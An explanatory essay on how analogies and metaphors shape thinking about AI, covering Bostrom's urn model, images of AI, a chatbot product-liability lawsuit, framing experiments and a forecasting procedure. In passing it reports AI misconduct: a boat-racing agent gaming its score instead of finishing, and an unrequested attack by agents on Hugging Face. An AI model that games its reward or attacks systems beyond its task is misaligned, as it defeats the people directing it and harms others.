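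In Bostrom's urn metaphor, a ball is black before anyone draws it, but in his hypothesis, whether a technology ruins the world depends on policing, governance and what else people have invented. He accepts that a vulnerability can close again once people can afford a defence against it. He also suggests that the inventions behind European expansion could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. This doesn't meet his own definition, under which a black ball destroys the civilization that invented it.

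An illustrative calculation shows why even a small risk is alarming in this picture. If every draw has the same chance q of being ruinous, and the draws are independent, the chance of surviving n draws is

S = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 draws is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of survival falls below half at the 69th draw and approaches zero as the draws continue indefinitely.

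That result depends on the draws being independent and the risk staying fixed. The table compares three cases in which the risk on the first draw is 1%.

| Assumption about the risk | Chance of surviving 100 draws | Chance of surviving 500 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every draw | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% at first, halving after every 100 draws | 37% | 14% |
| Equal chances that it is always 2% or always zero | 57% | 50% |

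In the second case, people get better at handling dangerous inventions, and their chance of surviving never falls below about 13%. In the third, nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls. Each safe draw is some evidence that it contains none, and 100 safe draws raise the probability of that from 50% to 88%. Some philosophers doubt that safe draws should reassure survivors this much, because nobody would be left to record drawing a black ball.

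Real inventions also affect one another. A fast method of making vaccines lowers the risk from a later discovery in biology, while cheap laboratory equipment could raise it. Even the rule against putting balls back makes the draws dependent. If the urn held 100 balls and one was black, people who drew all of them would be certain to find it. Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, set out to quantify the catastrophic risk in Bostrom's urn. Any such estimate needs an assumption about how one draw affects the next.

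Bostrom's remedy has been more controversial than his urn. He argues that general protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require constant surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention arrives. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that the urn contains black balls of this kind and still rejects the remedy as unhelpful. Bostrom's definition of technology includes institutional designs, so a worldwide surveillance system would itself be a ball from the urn. It could be a dangerous one, because a government that misused it might be impossible to remove.

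### Images of what AI is

The tool metaphor helps by keeping responsibility with the person who uses the AI system. Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue in a 2025 paper on radiology, described by Making Science Public, that calling the system an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor. But the tool metaphor can put too much blame on the user when the fault lies in the design. It also gives no reason to expect behaviour that nobody requested, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

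In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the tool image is dangerously comforting. He recalls seeing frightening shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding only clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find real creatures. He argues that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and he compares signs that a model recognises its own situation to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. He adds that his argument doesn't require the system to be conscious, because behaviour that its makers can't explain or predict is worrying either way.

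The creature image helps people ask what a system might do that its makers did not intend, but it is less useful for asking what the makers decided. Clark's own example is a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The boat never finished the race and instead circled through the same high-scoring targets, hitting walls and catching fire, because its training rewarded only the score. This was surprising, but it followed from the engineers' choice of reward, so the program could just as well be described as a badly designed machine. Clark also wants the public to force companies to share economic data and publish details of their safety problems, which would make sense under the tool image too.

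People who call AI alien emphasise how strange it is. One popular version is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The image is a useful warning that a system may solve a hard problem but fail at one a child could manage. But it hides how much of the system comes from people, who wrote the text it learned from and rated its answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the researcher Melanie Mitchell's warning that talk of "alien intelligence" can mislead even scientists. The paper recommends naming the specific abilities a system has shown.

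Others describe AI systems as humanity's children, or "mind children". The metaphor raises the questions of what makers owe to the things they make and whether people are setting a good example. However, parents can't copy a child, retrain it overnight or rent it to millions of customers. Parents also expect their children to take over eventually, so the metaphor makes a transfer of power to AI look natural and assumes that people should allow it.

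In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare today's large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the idea that the models are agents. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

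This view raises questions about money and power better than the others do. Writers want a good price for their work, the companies that distribute it want it cheaply, and a few large AI companies may be able to keep most of the gain. The view also suggests remedies, since societies developed libel law and peer review to deal with the faults of print. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that a statistical model gains accuracy in common cases at the expense of accuracy in rare ones. People who are poorly represented in the training data may therefore get worse answers, with no sign that anything is wrong.

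The weakness of this view is that it barely covers systems that act. Farrell and colleagues allow that more agent-like AI may exist one day, but in 2025 they put large models in the same class as library catalogues, which can't break into another company's computers. Farrell and colleagues could reply that markets and bureaucracies also do harm that nobody intended, and that people have always been too quick to treat such systems as if they had minds. That is a good reply to the claim that AI has desires, but a program with internet access still needs restrictions on what it can do.

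### A chatbot in court

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies. The companies could be liable for a defective design if the app was a product, but the First Amendment might protect them from most of her claims if its output was speech.

The company accordingly cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reports. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

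On 21 May 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Treating the app as a product also allows for a component maker, which has no equivalent in the comparison with a song. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that Google could be liable in that role because the mother alleged that Google had helped to build its models into the app.

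The judge left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. FIRE calls her analysis cursory. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts her scepticism with a ruling in which a Georgia state court suggested that a chatbot's output could be expressive speech. The Florida case has reportedly settled, according to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so no higher court will use it to choose between the comparisons.

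Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would apply product liability law to AI systems. Judges could then apply that law without first deciding whether a chatbot is more like a car or a song, although companies could still argue that the First Amendment limits it.

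## How analogies affect judgement

In court, lawyers present a judge with rival comparisons, but most people have to find their own. Experiments show that people often miss useful comparisons, and that irrelevant details can affect their decisions by bringing a poor comparison to mind.

### Missing a useful case

The best-known experiments use a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't cut out. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives the full dose.

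Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution as the doctor's ray problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined, and any large force would set off the mines. He sends small groups along different roads so that they all arrive at once. In one experiment with 143 students, 76% of those who read this story and were told it might help solved the ray problem, compared with 8% of those who read no story. Other students read about a general who divides his army in the same way to put on a parade. His problem was less like the doctor's, and 49% of these students solved the ray problem.

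The hint made a large difference in another experiment, in which 27 students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried the ray problem. After being told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved the problem, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint. Twelve of those 15 said afterwards that using the stories had not occurred to them. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so most of the students without a hint had the solution in memory but didn't use it.

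These groups were small, but later studies found similar results. Pedone et al. (2001) give typical success rates of about 10% with no story and 30% with one, with roughly another 50% succeeding after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people make the connection unprompted much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look unlike each other. Someone thinking about AI is therefore likely to remember the internet and miss a less similar case in which the same cause operated.

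The analogy also narrowed the students' search. Those who read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, compared with 2.1 among those who read no story. Only 2% of those who read the story suggested protecting the healthy tissue, compared with 28% of those who didn't.

People carry over bad solutions too. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem before they tried the doctor's. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, and ten of these then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time. That doesn't work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue still receive equal doses. Of the 22 students who thought of using several roads, nine carried over that good solution, which is about the same proportion.

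### Irrelevant reminders

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether superficial reminders of a past war affect advice about a new one. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked Stanford students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democratic neighbour. The essential facts were the same in both versions of the crisis. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall. Rusk was secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

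Students who read the version with echoes of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention. Yet when Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war, the two groups gave similar answers, so they didn't seem to know what had influenced them. This was a single experiment, and the students faced no consequences from their recommendations. Other researchers who repeated experiments on such subtle cues have often found weaker effects, as happened with a well-known study of metaphors for crime.

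### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes an experiment in which 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. The crime figures were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others favoured reforms such as better schools. Most students said the figures had influenced their answer, and only 3% mentioned the metaphor.

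In a second experiment, changing a single word in the report produced almost as large a gap. But the words "beast" and "virus" had no effect when people gave a synonym for one of them before reading a report without a metaphor. They also had no effect when the metaphor came in the report's last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next.

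Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers noted in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) that none of these experiments included a version that called crime just a "problem". They added one and ran four experiments, with 253 people in the Netherlands and 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. Each person ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of the top two involved enforcement. None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, the average was 1.05 among people who read the "beast" version, 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

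Reading about rising crime seemed to change people's minds, whichever word the report used. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. However, the earlier question was about the country's ten largest cities and the later one about a single city with a growing crime problem, which may explain part of the rise.

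Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch, as reform rather than enforcement. In 2011, 35 people had rated it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it at 37. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, the original effect reappeared, though it was much smaller. To avoid the problem, they also ran a new experiment that offered only two policies, police patrols and better education.

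The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement in the experiments that Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite in support of the effect. In the third row's experiment, people chose which part of the problem to investigate. The fourth row combines new data from Thibodeau and Boroditsky with some data from Steen and colleagues.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, own suggestions, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
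| 2011, own suggestions, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, choice of what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2015, choice of five policies, watch counted as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The reply is less convincing than it first appears. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, the combined data suggest that the virus metaphor slightly increased support for enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. Even with the new coding, a simple comparison of 34% with 30% gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +11 percentage points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did report a significant effect, but their statistical model let the effect differ by sex. The significant estimate is for women, and the estimate for men is close to zero.

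The experiment with two policies is better evidence, though its result only just reached statistical significance. It also undermines a 2011 claim that the metaphor made more difference than whether a person was a Democrat or a Republican. The gap between the metaphors was 8 points, compared with 22 between the parties.

### The size of the effect

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Each compared a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not, so the 2011 crime experiments didn't qualify. The researchers measured the effect as

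d = (m₁ − m₂)/s

where m₁ and m₂ are the average opinions of the two groups and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The overall result was d = 0.11. If opinions follow a bell curve, this means that about 54% of the people who saw a metaphor were further in the direction it suggested than the average person who did not. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Metaphorical wording alone had an effect of only 0.04, or just under 52%. The effect was 0.22, or about 59%, for what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a game. But a report that treats an election as a game usually contains different information, such as who leads in the polls, so the metaphor may not account for the whole effect. Studies in journals found larger effects than those in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter (0.13 compared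 with 0.05). That difference could be due to chance, or experiments that found an effect could have been more likely to be published in journals.

A single metaphorical word probably changes the opinions of a few people in a hundred at most. Stronger or repeated metaphors might have a larger effect. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors analysts study in real political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments. Most experiments also show people a metaphor only once, whereas someone who follows the news may read about an "AI race" every week for years.

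### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Government officials know more than most experimental participants, and they argue with colleagues who may know better analogies. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied such officials in *Analogies at War* (1992), using documents and interviews about the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to South Vietnam.

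Three past cases were prominent in the debate. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and officials took from this the lesson that aggression should be resisted early. In Korea, the United States had saved the South from a communist invasion, but China entered the war in late 1950 as American troops advanced through the North. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated a French army, which suggested that the Americans could lose too.

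Khong argued that the Korean War was the most influential analogy. The Munich analogy could explain why President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to fight in Vietnam, but not why they preferred gradual bombing and a limited ground war to harsher plans. The Korean analogy could explain both, because it suggested that intervention could work and that attacking North Vietnam too hard might bring in China.

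Korea and Vietnam also looked alike, since both were Asian countries divided between a communist north and an anti-communist south. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned his colleagues about the differences. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and was defending a fairly stable government against an army that had marched openly across a border. In Vietnam it faced guerrillas and a series of coups. Ball preferred to compare the war to France's defeat in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo rejecting that comparison.

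Officials may also choose a policy first and then cite history to defend it. Khong replied that they used the same analogies in private, where they didn't need to persuade the public, and that the Korean analogy fits the details of the policy they chose. This only partly answers the objection, because officials also try to persuade one another in private. At a White House meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge compared hesitation over Vietnam with the weakness shown at Munich while arguing for more troops. Johnson also had reasons to fear China apart from the memory of Korea, since China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964.

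The evidence that an analogy affected an official's judgement is stronger if the official cited it before forming a view, or changed the view when the analogy proved faulty. Johnson's advisers mostly kept using the Korea analogy after Ball had listed its faults, but they might have done so whether they sincerely believed in it or were using it as an excuse.

### Structured analogies

People can make better use of analogies if they follow rules. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a set of rules in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover battle, and asked them to predict each outcome from a list. Some used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and noted which listed outcome each case would suggest. An administrator then took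 the forecast from the case the expert had rated most similar.

Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among those who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

Relevant experience was not randomly assigned, so the 60% may partly reflect what the experts who had it already knew about such disputes. The comparison between 46% and 32% is better evidence for the method, but it comes from only eight conflicts. The method would also be harder to apply to a technology such as electricity, because no living expert has direct experience of electrifying a factory in 1910.

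The method may work partly because the experts didn't make the final forecast. Someone who has listed several cases can't easily ignore the closest one just because it points to an unwelcome outcome.

### Metaphors and trust in AI

Myra Cheng and colleagues report the large American survey of AI metaphors mentioned earlier in *From tools to thieves* (2025). They explain that they asked for metaphors because people often struggle to put their attitudes to a new technology into words. They sorted the answers into 20 main metaphors and used language models to score how warm, competent and human each answer made AI sound.

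The metaphors and scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to adopt it. That is a substantial link for a survey of attitudes, but it doesn't show that metaphors create trust. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust AI companies. The crime experiments are better evidence about cause because researchers assigned the metaphors at random. Those experiments suggest that giving a person a new metaphor would have a much smaller effect.

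Trust is also a poor measure of what people want governments to do. A person can happily use a chatbot for recipes and still want the government to test powerful models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who see AI as a threat to their livelihoods may favour restrictions on it. To learn whether metaphors affect policy views, researchers would have to assign metaphors at random and ask people about particular laws.

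Discussing metaphors openly may make them more useful. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked some people to compare two metaphors for crime, a beast and a virus, and those people could work out which policies each metaphor supported. The experiment didn't test whether noticing this protects people from a metaphor's influence.

### A procedure for using a historical case

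The best-known practical advice on using history comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the subject to government officials at Harvard and wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986). One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

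Neustadt and May thought the officials should have separated what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed, and then listed the similarities and differences between 1918 and 1976. They also praised Russell Alexander, a doctor on the advisory committee, for asking what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone.

The procedure below combines this advice with the experimental evidence and the need to identify a cause that both cases share.

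| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim in plain words, with an outcome and a date | No direct test in work on analogies |
| 2. List several cases where the same cause may have operated, including one that ended differently, and rate how close each is | Green and Armstrong tested listing and rating, but did not require a case that ended differently |
| 3. For the closest case, separate what is known, unclear and presumed, and list likenesses and differences | Neustadt and May's experience with past decisions, not experiments |
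| 4. Check whether the cause is present now | Philosophical argument, with no test of whether it improves forecasts |
| 5. Give a probability, and write down what would change it | In forecasting tournaments, people who updated often were more accurate, but better forecasters may simply update more |

Suppose someone claims that AI will be slow to raise productivity because electricity took about forty years to spread through American factories. For the first step, one could restate this claim as a forecast that American output per hour will grow by an average of less than 2.5% a year from 2026 to 2035.

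Steam power and computers, like the electric motor, took decades to raise productivity noticeably. But after Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793, American cotton output rose several times over within ten years, because the gin removed seeds faster and planters could use it without reorganising the rest of their work. Planters also bought many more enslaved people to grow the extra cotton. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI is more like the gin, which fitted into existing work, or the electric motor, which raised productivity only after owners redesigned their factories.

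For the third step, we know that electricity brought large gains only after that redesign, but it is unclear how much offices must change to benefit from AI. The claim presumes that people will have to plan the changes without much help from AI. Both technologies can be used in almost every industry, but AI reaches most offices over connections they already have, while electricity needed new wires and often new buildings.

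The fourth step requires evidence from firms. A forecaster could compare firms that only gave their staff AI with similar firms that also reorganised the work. If only the second group gained much, the need to reorganise work, which delayed the gains from electricity, probably applies to AI too.

The last step can use the earlier formula, P = r·p + (1 − r)·b, with illustrative numbers. American output per hour has grown by less than 2.5% a year for roughly half the time since 1947. If AI doesn't require much reorganisation, slow growth is less likely than that record suggests, so b might be 0.4. If AI does require it, p might be 0.8. A forecaster who thinks the electricity mechanism probably applies might set r at 0.6, which makes the probability of slow growth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. If firms then turned out to gain just as much without reorganising, the forecaster might lower r to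 0.2, and the probability would fall to 0.48.
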